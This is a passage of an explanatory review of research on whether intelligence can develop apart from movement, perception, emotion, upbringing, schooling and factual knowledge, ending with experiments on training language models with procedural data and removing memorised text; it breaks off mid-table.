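Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Children with type I, the most severe of the three main childhood types, never sit up without help. Those with type II sit but never walk unaided, and those with type III learn to walk but may later need a wheelchair. If intelligence develops through physical action, these children should have trouble acquiring it.

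In 2002 Axel von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 patients with spinal muscular atrophy, aged 6 to 18, along with 45 unaffected siblings and 59 other healthy children. According to *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review, the patients had normal intelligence, and the adolescents among them scored higher than the healthy groups. Von Gontard's team suggested that the adolescents had developed mental skills to make up for their physical limits. Scores did not differ between the three types of the disease.

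However, only 18 of the children tested had type I, the type that matters most here, and some of those were borderline cases of type II. Of the 261 patients in the original sample, 128 had died, most of them with type I.

Later studies give a less uniform picture. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, which adds two new cases of impairment, lists two small studies of younger children:

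- Twelve children with type II, aged 18 months to three years, searched for things in space as well as healthy children did.
- Twelve children with type I, aged three to four and a half, did worse than healthy children at matching pairs. The researchers linked this to paralysis and to the children's difficulty in communicating.

*Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, a review from June 2026, finds that overall IQ is generally normal in types II and III of the disease. Working memory and processing speed are lower, especially in type II, and physically weaker children have slower processing speeds. The low speed scores are probably partly an artefact, since the standard tests require children to mark answers with a pencil against the clock. The pencil marking can't explain the low working-memory scores, because those tests are mostly spoken. In type I, overall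 development scores are low mainly because they include items such as sitting and standing.

Findings in adults with spinal muscular atrophy are mixed. *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* reports better executive function in adults with poorer physical function, but *Cognitive Impairment in Adult Patients with 5q-Associated Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports cognitive deficits.

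So walking doesn't seem to be necessary for normal intelligence. It is still uncertain whether children who can hardly move at all develop it equally well. If they do worse, the cause could be breathing problems, fewer conversations or an effect of the gene on the brain, rather than the lack of movement itself. New drugs may make the question easier to study, because more children with type I now survive.

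### People born without hands

Some embodied theories claim, more specifically, that people understand an action by simulating it with the brain's systems for movement. These theories predict that someone born without hands should have trouble with tasks about hands.

One such task shows drawings of hands at odd angles and asks whether each is a left or a right. People take longer when the position would be awkward for their own hand, and many researchers took the delay as a sign of simulation. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports on D.C., who was born without upper limbs and has never felt a phantom limb. D.C. was as fast and accurate as the comparison group and slowed down for awkward positions just as they did, so the delay can't depend on experience of moving one's own hands.

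In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that people born without upper limbs recognise other people's hand actions as well as anyone else does. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* describes them as equally fast and accurate, with the same biases and very similar brain activity. It also reports that some people with facial paralysis from birth recognise expressions efficiently without ever having made them. According to the paper, these people may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate. This would matter little to a defender of separability, since a second route to an ability shows that the first isn't necessary.

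But a follow-up to the 2016 study, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, partly reverses its conclusion. People born without upper limbs again recognised mimed hand actions normally, but they were at a disadvantage in more difficult viewing conditions. Having hands seems to help people recognise others' hand actions when the view is poor, but it doesn't seem necessary for recognising them.

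### The action-sentence compatibility effect

Researchers also tried to detect simulation in ordinary readers. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. For example, they were faster to judge "Andy delivered the pizza to you" when answering required a movement towards the body. This action-sentence compatibility effect became prominent evidence that understanding language involves the systems for bodily movement.

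The action-sentence compatibility effect did not replicate. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) announced their methods in advance and looked for it again in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. According to *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in the field, 18 laboratories tested more than 1,000 people, and the average effect was close to zero. Glenberg took part in the replication, so hostility to the original theory can't explain the result.

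The consensus paper offers a partial defence of the theory. In almost every laboratory the results formed two clusters, one showing the expected effect and the other its reverse, and the procedure was complicated enough that it may have affected how people responded. This could be worth following up, but the original theory predicted faster responses for matching movements. If it also allows slower ones, it needs to predict in advance which people will show which effect.

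Even a reliable effect might not have shown that readers simulate the events they read about. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that many of the sentences ended in phrases such as "to you" or "to Andy", and readers might have reacted only to those last words. The failure removes one argument for embodied cognition but leaves open whether bodies matter to thought in other ways.

### What people born blind know about appearance

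People who have never seen can learn much about how things look. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarises two earlier studies. In one, most blind participants could name the right colours for fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. In the other, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows.

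In 2025, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found, using gestures and lists of features, that blind and sighted people shared most of their knowledge but differed in fine detail, most of all about animals, which people seldom handle. According to *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the two groups also differ more over how similar various birds are than over how similar places such as swamps and bays are. The brains of people born blind nevertheless respond to living things in a specialised way.

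Such differences aren't always gaps in knowledge. Sighted people in industrial societies tend to compare animals by appearance, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. So two people can disagree about which birds are alike without either being less intelligent.

These findings fit Harnad's view that only some words need a direct connection to perception. A blind person who has touched a banana can learn from conversation that it is yellow. The studies don't show that a person could learn every word from conversation, since blind people connect many words to touch, sound and movement.

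The same difficulty affects all the evidence about missing limbs and senses. The children with spinal muscular atrophy could see and hear, D.C. could walk and watch other people's hands, and all of them had someone to look after them. If any one of several sources of experience is enough, removing them one at a time can't show that a mind needs at least one. These people also had human brains, which evolved in animals that moved, perceived and lived in groups. They may have inherited some of what people normally learn through their bodies, and a machine doesn't start with that inheritance.

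### Normal intelligence and bad decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes these patients as having average intelligence and memory but making everyday decisions against their long-term interests.

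To measure the problem, the researchers designed the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card brings a gain, and some also bring a loss:

| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $250 down |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $250 down |
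| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | $250 up |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 up |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. The researchers also measured the electrical conductivity of the players' skin, which rises when emotion makes them sweat. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that the patients reacted to wins and losses but, unlike healthy players, did not develop a reaction before choosing from a bad deck.

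Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links it to the bodily feeling that followed. Later the feeling, or a trace of it, returns as a warning before the person has worked out what is wrong. In his view, the patients could no longer form or use these links.

The payoffs allow other explanations. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* stresses that the decks differ in how often players lose as well as in the final result. No card in deck C costs more than it pays, so a player might choose it just to avoid losses, without any sense of the long run. A player who draws only from deck B is $800 ahead before the first loss, which comes on the ninth card. To do well, that player has to give up a preference that has won money so far, so the patients may have had trouble changing their minds rather than looking ahead.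 A rival cognitive hypothesis is that players consciously work out which decks are good, in which case the sweating could be a result of that knowledge rather than its source.

Damasio's own theory also gives the body a smaller role than its name suggests. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, it includes an "as-if body loop", in which the brain reactivates the stored emotional response without any change in the body. If most decisions work this way, the body helps a person acquire good judgement but isn't always needed when they use it.

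Someone who thinks intelligence is separable can argue that these patients kept their intelligence when their emotional guidance failed, as one would expect if the two have separate mechanisms. A critic can answer that the tests did not detect what had gone wrong. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success in achieving goals, and by that definition the patients had lost some intelligence, whatever their scores.

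Other frontal injuries support the critic's point about tests. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) note that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts patients' failures on several classical laboratory tests, but not their failures on a task closer to everyday life. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes a similar exception for multitasking, which involves keeping a main goal in mind while working on smaller ones.

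Neither point shows that every intelligent system needs emotion. A short program that tried each deck and kept a running average of the results would soon avoid A and B without feeling anything. But the game's designers had already given every outcome a dollar value. Nobody does that for a person choosing a job or a business partner, and the patients also made bad decisions in daily life.

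## Studies of upbringing, schooling and mental training

Injuries mostly show what a mind no longer needs once it has developed. To find out what makes intelligence develop, researchers have compared children with different upbringings and people with different amounts of schooling, and have tried to train mental capacities directly. AI developers face a similar question when they want a model to become more intelligent in general, not just better at the tasks it was trained on.

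### A trial of foster care in Bucharest

Studies of orphanages have long suggested that early deprivation lowers intelligence. According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, children adopted from institutions at a later age generally had lower IQs. None of these studies assigned children at random, so families may have chosen the healthiest and brightest children first.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project removed that problem. Its researchers selected 136 children under 31 months old who were living in institutions, where children often had few carers, rigid routines and little conversation or play. They drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which 68 would go to foster families. Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the researchers set up and paid for their own network. The other 68 children stayed in institutions unless the authorities found them a family.

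By the age of four and a half, about 40 of those 68 had moved to families as well. The researchers still compared the two groups as originally drawn. Comparing only the children who stayed where they were would have brought back the old problem, because the authorities might have moved the brighter ones first. Keeping the original groups means the results probably understate the effect of living in a family.

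| Age at test | Foster care | Care as usual | Never in an institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3½ years | 85.7 | 77.1 | 103.4 |
| 4½ years | 81.0 | 73.3 | 109.3 |
| 18 years | 73.5 | 64.7 | 94.8 |

The tests differed from age to age, so only the comparisons within a row mean much. The last row comes from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022), which estimates that foster care gave a 9-point IQ advantage at age 18, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 17 points. This difference lasted, whereas many programmes for young children raise IQ for only a few years.

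At 18, the foster care group's advantage was statistically significant for verbal comprehension (11 points) and processing speed (8 points), but not for perceptual reasoning (6 points) or working memory (8 points). The estimated gain in working memory was slightly larger than the gain in processing speed, and missed significance only because the estimate was less precise. Foster care seems more likely to have produced a broad gain than a gain in one skill, though 95 participants are too few to be sure.

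Humphreys and colleagues also tried to work out how foster care had helped. The researchers had filmed the children with their carers at 30 and 42 months and rated the carers on qualities such as sensitivity, warmth and efforts to stimulate the child. Statistically, the quality of care accounted for about half of the IQ advantage, and the security of the child's attachment for 71%. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) Height, weight, head size and motor development did not account for the advantage. This suggests that relationships mattered more than physical growth, but the children were randomly assigned only to foster care or institutions, not to better care or more secure attachment. A bright, responsive child may draw more warmth from a carer, and foster homes may also have differed from institutions in food, schools and neighbourhoods.

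Foster care closed only part of the gap. At 18, participants who had ever lived in an institution scored 26 IQ points lower than young people from the same area who never had. Deprivation may not explain all of this difference, because nobody assigned children to institutions at random, and their mothers may have had worse nutrition and medical care during pregnancy. Children who stayed with one foster family throughout did best, but a low IQ may make a placement more likely to break down.

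The final test also has weaknesses. Of the original 136 children, 41 were missing, and five of those who took part were too impaired to complete it. The researchers used a children's test, with norms for 16-year-olds, because some participants had scored at the very bottom of the scale on earlier tests.

### Romanian children in British families

Romanian children who moved to Britain seem to have recovered better. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them and 52 adoptees from within the UK. Most of the Romanian children had entered institutions in their first few months and had spent up to 43 months there. *Do natural experiments have an important future* argues that this came close to a real experiment, because virtually no children had left the institutions before Romania's government fell in 1989. Families therefore hadn't already taken the healthiest ones, although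 British parents may still have chosen among those who remained.

The same paper reports that more than six months in an institution led to problems that lasted into adulthood, such as inattention, emotional difficulties and autism-like symptoms, "but not cognitive impairment". The follow-up of the adoptees as young adults, *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (2017), counted only an IQ below 80 as cognitive impairment, so it would not have counted someone who scored 90 but would otherwise have scored 110. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the adoptees did have lower IQs as adults, and that abnormal brain structure explained part of the difference.

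Intelligence still recovered better than many other aspects of development. Maughan, a member of the research team, suggests in *Long-term sequelae of early deprivation* that early cognitive problems may be easier to reverse, that institutions may cause them in a different way, or that adoptive homes may be a stronger remedy for them.

Nobody can say exactly why these children did better than the ones in Bucharest. According to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, they had spent a little over a year in institutions on average. The Bucharest children were nearly two when foster care began. The adopted children also went to relatively well-off homes. Leaving institutions earlier may explain the difference, but King's College London cautions that the study couldn't identify a critical period, because the children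 had entered institutions at different ages and stayed for different lengths of time.

### What a year of school adds

People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but people who score higher also tend to stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. It included only studies that used one of three methods to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of ability.

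| Method | Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting for an earlier score | People with similar early scores but different lengths of education | 1.2 | The early test measures ability imperfectly |
| Changes in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who didn't | 2.1 | Mostly concerns people who would have left early |
| School-entry dates | Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 | Shows nothing about adults |

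A study in Norway used the second method. The country had raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, one district after another. Men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, so researchers could compare men whose districts had already changed with men whose districts hadn't. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 points.

The third method uses cutoff dates for school entry. If a school admits only children born before 1 January, a child born on 30 December starts a year earlier than one born on 2 January, although they are almost the same age. Researchers measure how much scores rise with age within a grade, then look for an extra jump between one grade and the next. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

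This method gave the largest gains, but they were larger on tests of subjects that schools teach (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points). Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether these gains lasted into adulthood. The gains from changes in the law did seem to last, with no sign of fading in people as old as 71.

A more serious objection to the first method is that universities select for ability. If two eleven-year-olds both score 110 and only one goes on to university, that child was probably cleverer than the score showed and would have pulled ahead anyway. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the estimated benefit of higher education shrinks once researchers allow for this. The Norwegian evidence is more convincing because a new law doesn't select pupils by ability.

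### General ability or particular skills

A test score can rise without a rise in the general factor, g. Spearman wrote in 1927 that education had a dominant influence on differences in specific abilities but normally little, if any, on g. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't check this because most of the studies they analyzed reported scores on single tests.

An earlier paper had tried to. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11, and who took ten tests at about 70. They compared three models, all of which allowed for the score at 11:

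- Education raises g, which raises the scores on all the tests.
- Education raises g, and also raises some scores directly.
- Education raises particular scores directly and has no effect on g.

If schooling raised only g, it would raise every score in proportion to how strongly the test reflects g. The model in which schooling had no effect on g fitted the data best. People with more education did better than expected on seven of the tests, most of all on remembering stories. They did no better at repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, or remembering a series of positions, all of which depend on working memory.

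The other two models also fitted the data well, which makes the result less decisive. Almost sixty years of work, experience and ageing separated the two rounds of testing, so a general benefit could have existed at 20 and disappeared by 70. The participants also differed little in years of schooling, and they had taken only one test as children, which measures early g less well than ten tests would.

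In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) used school-entry dates to study 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, and found that schooling raised working memory and fluid reasoning as well as crystallised ability. That could be a gain in general intelligence (g). But *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests more ordinary explanations, such as knowledge giving pupils better strategies for reasoning and taking tests. Schools teach many things at once, and many separate improvements would look much like a general one.

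### Training working memory

Training a single capacity tests transfer more cleanly. Working memory, which holds and updates information for a few seconds, is an obvious choice because people with better working memory also tend to be better at fluid reasoning. In Kovacs and Conway's theory, working memory is part of a bottleneck that limits performance on many tests. If training widened that bottleneck, scores on all those tests should rise.

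A common exercise is the n-back task. The trainee watches a series of items and responds whenever one matches the item a set number of places earlier. If the number is two, the trainee should respond to the second A in the series C, A, T, A. As the trainee improves, the program increases the number.

Monica Melby-Lervåg and her colleagues combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises their comparison of trainees with people who had done some other activity. The gains are in standard deviations, each equal to 15 points on an IQ scale.

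| Tested on | Gain in standard deviations | Equivalent in IQ points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained task, or one very like it | 0.8 | 12 |
| Other working-memory tasks | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | Under 0.1 on average | Under 1.5 |

Even the small effect on reasoning is doubtful. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people in each group. In four of those studies, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, so most of the apparent benefit came from an unexplained decline in people who hadn't trained.

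In *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and their colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses covering children with and without learning disabilities and healthy adults. They also looked at training in music, chess and video games. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the average effect on abilities unlike those trained was zero, and there was no real variation between studies.

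Defenders of training include Jacky Au and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and concluded that training does transfer to abilities quite different from those trained, according to *Are training and transfer effects of working memory updating training modulated*. Susanne Jaeggi, who ran some of the best-known experiments, attributes the mixed results to differences in method and between people. She lists the length of training, the quality of instructions, motivation and earlier ability among the possible causes, according to *Investigating the Improvement of Decoding Abilities and Working Memory in Children*. On this view, averaging the results of all participants hides a real benefit for those who train properly.

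In one of Jaeggi's experiments, the trained children as a whole did no better on tests of fluid intelligence than the control group, but those who had improved most on the training task did. This second comparison is weak because the groups were no longer random, and children who improve quickly on one task may learn anything quickly. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* divided its trainees in the same way and found no such difference. Sala and Gobet's result also counts against explanations based on method, because real differences between programmes should have produced real variation between studies.

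A better reply is that the training was too short to show what longer training could do. The studies that Melby-Lervåg's team combined typically gave about ten hours, compared with hundreds in a school year. Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017), in *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory*, gave children ten sessions and found that their working memory improved but their intelligence did not change. However, the training was long enough to produce large gains on the trained tasks, and if those gains came from greater working memory capacity, at least some of them should have spread to other tasks.

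Training can help with new tasks if it teaches a method. In *Far-Transfer Effects of Strategy-Based Working Memory Training*, Chan, Mueller and Masson (2019) randomly assigned 64 children aged 6 to 9 to a control group or to groups trained in ways of remembering things, such as repeating them. All the trained groups then did better than the control group on an unfamiliar problem-solving task. The groups were small, but the result is plausible, since a child who has learned to repeat things under her breath can use that technique while solving a puzzle, even if her general capacity hasn't grown.

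### Children and apes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same sixteen tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children to find out what is special about human intelligence. The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between hiding places and choosing the larger of two amounts. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated way to open a tube and using someone's gaze or gestures to find a reward.

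*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a study by Herrmann and colleagues that compared children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children were right about three-quarters of the time and both apes about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results didn't support the explanation that people simply have more general intelligence than apes, because the children should then have done better on both kinds of task.

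They proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis instead. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Children have unusually good social skills before their physical reasoning is any better than a chimpanzee's.
2. These skills let them learn from other people, through imitation, pointing and later language.
3. Other people have knowledge and techniques that no individual could invent alone, such as writing and numbers.
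4. So much of the superiority of adult human thinking, even about physical objects, comes from what children learn through their social skills.

The experiment supports the first step much better than the last. An adult understands machines better than a two-year-old does, but the adult has an older brain as well as more education, and a single test at one age can't separate the effects of the two.

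Frans de Waal and colleagues questioned the comparison in 2008 because the children dealt with an adult of their own species, while the apes had to interpret another species' behaviour. Herrmann's side can reply that the chimpanzees did well on the physical tasks, which a human also ran, but choosing the larger pile of food doesn't require interpreting that person's intentions. Chimpanzees also have more social understanding than the battery might suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards where someone would wrongly expect to find an object, even though they knew it had gone.

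Later results raise doubts about how well the tasks distinguish between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. Ravens have also matched the apes. Apes may be no better than monkeys and ravens at these tasks, but if the battery misses real differences between a baboon and a chimpanzee, the tie between chimpanzees and children on the physical tasks is weak evidence that their abilities are equal. The difference in the social scores is harder to dismiss this way, although the objection about human testers still applies.

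Another version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis concerns evolution. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) argue that where animals have more chances to learn from one another, natural selection also makes them better at learning alone. They compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Among zoo animals kept in similar surroundings, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. They were also more cautious and explored things less roughly, which may have helped. The two species have evolved other differences besides sociability, so this evidence is only suggestive.

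Even if both versions are right, they show only that society is a cause of intelligence, not that it is a component. Forss and colleagues' account implies that descent from sociable ancestors can make an animal good at solving problems by itself. A cause can also have substitutes, as when foster and adoptive parents did at least part of what birth parents usually do for the Romanian children. But those substitutes were people, and even the children who stayed in the institutions had carers and one another. No researcher could ethically raise a child on text alone, so studies of people can't show whether intelligence could develop without any company.

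## Experiments that try to train reasoning apart from knowledge

Researchers can control everything a neural network learns from, which they cannot do with a child, and can train an identical copy on different material for comparison. A language model normally learns facts and how to use them from the same text. If reasoning can be learned separately from knowledge, a model should be able to learn some of it from material that contains no facts. If the two have separate mechanisms, researchers should be able to damage a model's memory for facts without damaging its reasoning. If reasoning is a single capacity, practice in mathematics should also improve reasoning in other subjects.

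### Brackets, lists and cells

Procedural data are training sequences generated by simple rules, and they contain no facts about the world. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) briefly trained networks on such data before giving them any ordinary material. One rule produces balanced brackets, such as ([{}]), in which every bracket closes in the right order. Another removes repeats from a list, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. A third, Rule 110, updates a row of cells that are on or off, using each cell's state and its neighbours' states to determine its next state.

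Their first experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a very small network on one kind of procedural data.
2. They trained it further on a test task, such as addition, sorting or recall.
3. They compared its accuracy with that of an identical network that had skipped the first step.
4. They repeated the experiment with procedural sequences whose symbols they had shuffled.

In the recall task, the network receives 30 markers, each followed by a value. It then receives one of the markers again and has to output its value. Accuracy was about 10% without procedural training and 98% after training on balanced brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the last one still open earlier in the sequence, and it probably reuses that ability to find the marker.

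The advantage disappeared when the first stage of training used shuffled sequences, which contain the same symbols in the same proportions but have no pattern. Extra training time can't explain the advantage, then. Jiang and colleagues also shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy fell sharply, so the first stage of training must have left some definite structure in the network.

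The benefit depended on the rule. These are the percentages the networks got right:

| First stage of training | Recall | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing repeats | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Both, in different layers | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Training the network to remove repeats made it better at sorting and much worse at reversed addition, while training it on Rule 110 had the opposite effects. If the training had strengthened a general capacity for reasoning, all four scores would have risen.

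The network in the last row combines layers from two others. These networks have attention layers, which bring together information from different positions in a sequence, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Jiang and colleagues took the attention layers from the network that had learned to remove repeats and the feed-forward layers from the one that had learned Rule 110. After practice on each task, the combined network beat the untrained one on all four. This is good evidence of separability in mechanism, in the sense that one can move some skills between networks. But these are several narrow skills, and the networks had only two layers, so a bigger one might have learned recall without help.

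Jiang and colleagues then tried larger models with ordinary web text, computer code and mathematics. They measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). With 2.1 million procedural tokens, equal to 0.3% of the usual amount of web text, a model needed only 55% of the usual text to reach the same loss, so each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of text. For code, 0.2% procedural tokens cut the requirement to 67%, and for mathematics, which gained least, about 0.65% cut it to 86%.

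That last result is odd if procedural data teach reasoning, because mathematics presumably needs more reasoning than web text does. Jiang and colleagues had expected substantial gains in mathematics. One possible explanation is that a program also generated the mathematics problems, so they already taught many of the same patterns.

### Grids with a hidden rule

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, wanted procedural data with more variety than brackets. Each of their sequences starts with a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell is randomly given one of ten states. A small network with random weights computes each cell's next state from the 3-by-3 block around it, and a program applies this rule to the whole grid repeatedly. Almost every sequence has its own rule, so a language model gains little by memorising rules. To predict the next grid,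 it has to infer the current rule from the earlier grids.

They trained models with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of these grids, and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. For comparison, they replaced the grids with balanced brackets or the same amount of ordinary text for some models, and skipped the first stage for others.

Lee and colleagues report perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion weights, training on grids lowered the final perplexity by 4 to 6%, for example from 20 to about 19. Models that skipped the first stage needed up to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity. The grids also worked better than a first stage with ten times as much ordinary text.

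The effect on reasoning was less consistent. On GSM8K, the elementary-school word problems, the score rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Both figures count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is right, so they overstate how often a single answer is correct. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score rose much more, from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts each, but on a programming test the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The grids clearly helped the models predict text, but it is less clear whether they taught anything a person would recognise as reasoning.

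As with the simpler rules, no one kind of grid was best for everything. Lee and colleagues measured each sequence's complexity by how much a file-compression program could shrink it. Code, which compresses well, gained most from fairly simple grids, while web text gained most from complicated ones.

The two studies also disagree about which part of a network transfers the benefit to ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers mattered most, and that keeping the feed-forward layers made models worse at web text. Jiang and colleagues found the feed-forward layers more useful for natural language. If there is a separate mechanism for abstract reasoning, researchers haven't agreed on where it is.

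### Logical proofs and a wider range of problems

Jiang and colleagues trained their models on at most about 10 billion tokens of ordinary material. With so little training, procedural data might only give models a head start, and others would eventually catch up. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained for ten times as long and used formal derivations, a richer kind of procedural data. A derivation is a proof in symbols, such as getting Q from "P" and "if P then Q". They collected 247 rules of inference and had a program chain them backwards from a conclusion to its premises. The program renamed the symbols at random so that a model couldn't rely on particular letters. They then trained a model with 254 million weights to predict the next step of each proof.

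Other copies of the model trained first on balanced brackets or on list-processing data of the kind Jiang and colleagues used, or skipped this stage. All of them then trained on about 100 billion tokens of text.

| First stage of training | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| List processing | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Balanced brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% |
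| Formal derivations | 11.07 | 87.4% |

The models that began with procedural data predicted text better throughout the run, so they had gained more than a head start. But their final perplexities were at most about 1% lower, compared with the 4 to 6% that Lee and colleagues found in larger models. The differences on the tests were much bigger. The model that began with derivations stayed well ahead and reached an average test score of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the model with no first stage.

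The size of this lead is uncertain because each condition had only one full training run. The 17 tests were also those on which at least one model had reached 80%, which may favour the winner. The comparison may also have been unfair to the list-processing data. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino used about 2.5 billion tokens of it, more than a thousand times the amount that had worked for Jiang and colleagues, who had found that more isn't always better. The tests covered skills such as handling word endings, reading comprehension and combining simple operations, so the results show that practice in logic can help a model learn language, but not how well it reasons.

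Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, tested breadth instead. They wrote 50 programs that generate problems in mathematics, logic, planning, games, code and other areas. They took models that had already learned from text and trained them further, either on ordinary material alone or with procedural problems in place of 20% of it. These are the average scores of a model with 3 billion weights, over five runs:

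| Test | Ordinary material only | With 50 kinds of problem | With narrow procedural data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading, with counting and arithmetic) | 33.1 | 41.7 | 31.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 46.8 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.7 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 43.6 | 45.3 | 42.3 |

Training on the narrow data, again modelled on those of Jiang and colleagues, made the model slightly worse on three of the four tests. Training on the broad collection helped on all four, but only the gain on DROP was large. DROP answers are usually a number or a few words, like the answers to the generated problems, so part of that gain could come from learning to answer briefly. The model got no worse at predicting long replies, which rules out a general shift towards short answers, but it may have learned when a short answer is appropriate.

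If breadth is what helps, the simplest explanation is that the model learned many skills and each test needs a few of them. Sileo and colleagues also wrote out every step of a correct algorithm for tasks such as finding the shortest route through a network. Models trained on these reasoning steps did worse on other tasks than models trained only on the answers.

Sileo and colleagues built and repeatedly corrected the winning collection themselves, which gave it an advantage. When they checked an older collection of 105 tasks, they found serious defects in 13, including a scoring program that gave full marks for any non-blank answer.

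### Removing what a model has memorised

The second approach tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 7 billion weights that could recite many passages from its training text. They needed a way to find the weights responsible without knowing which passages the model had memorised.

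They used curvature, which is how sharply the error rises when someone nudges the weights in a particular direction. Suppose one nudge adds 1 to the error on each of 1,000 passages, and another adds 100 to the error on a single passage and nothing to the rest. The second direction is vital to that one passage, but its average effect is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the first. Directions with a low average effect are therefore good candidates for memorised material, while those with a high average are probably part of something the model uses all the time.

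The procedure had three steps:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and estimated the average curvature in different directions.
2. They split the weights in the feed-forward parts of three late layers into components and ranked these by curvature.
3. They kept the top components, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it could continue 3.4%. Other abilities suffered very unequally:

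| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
| --- | --- |
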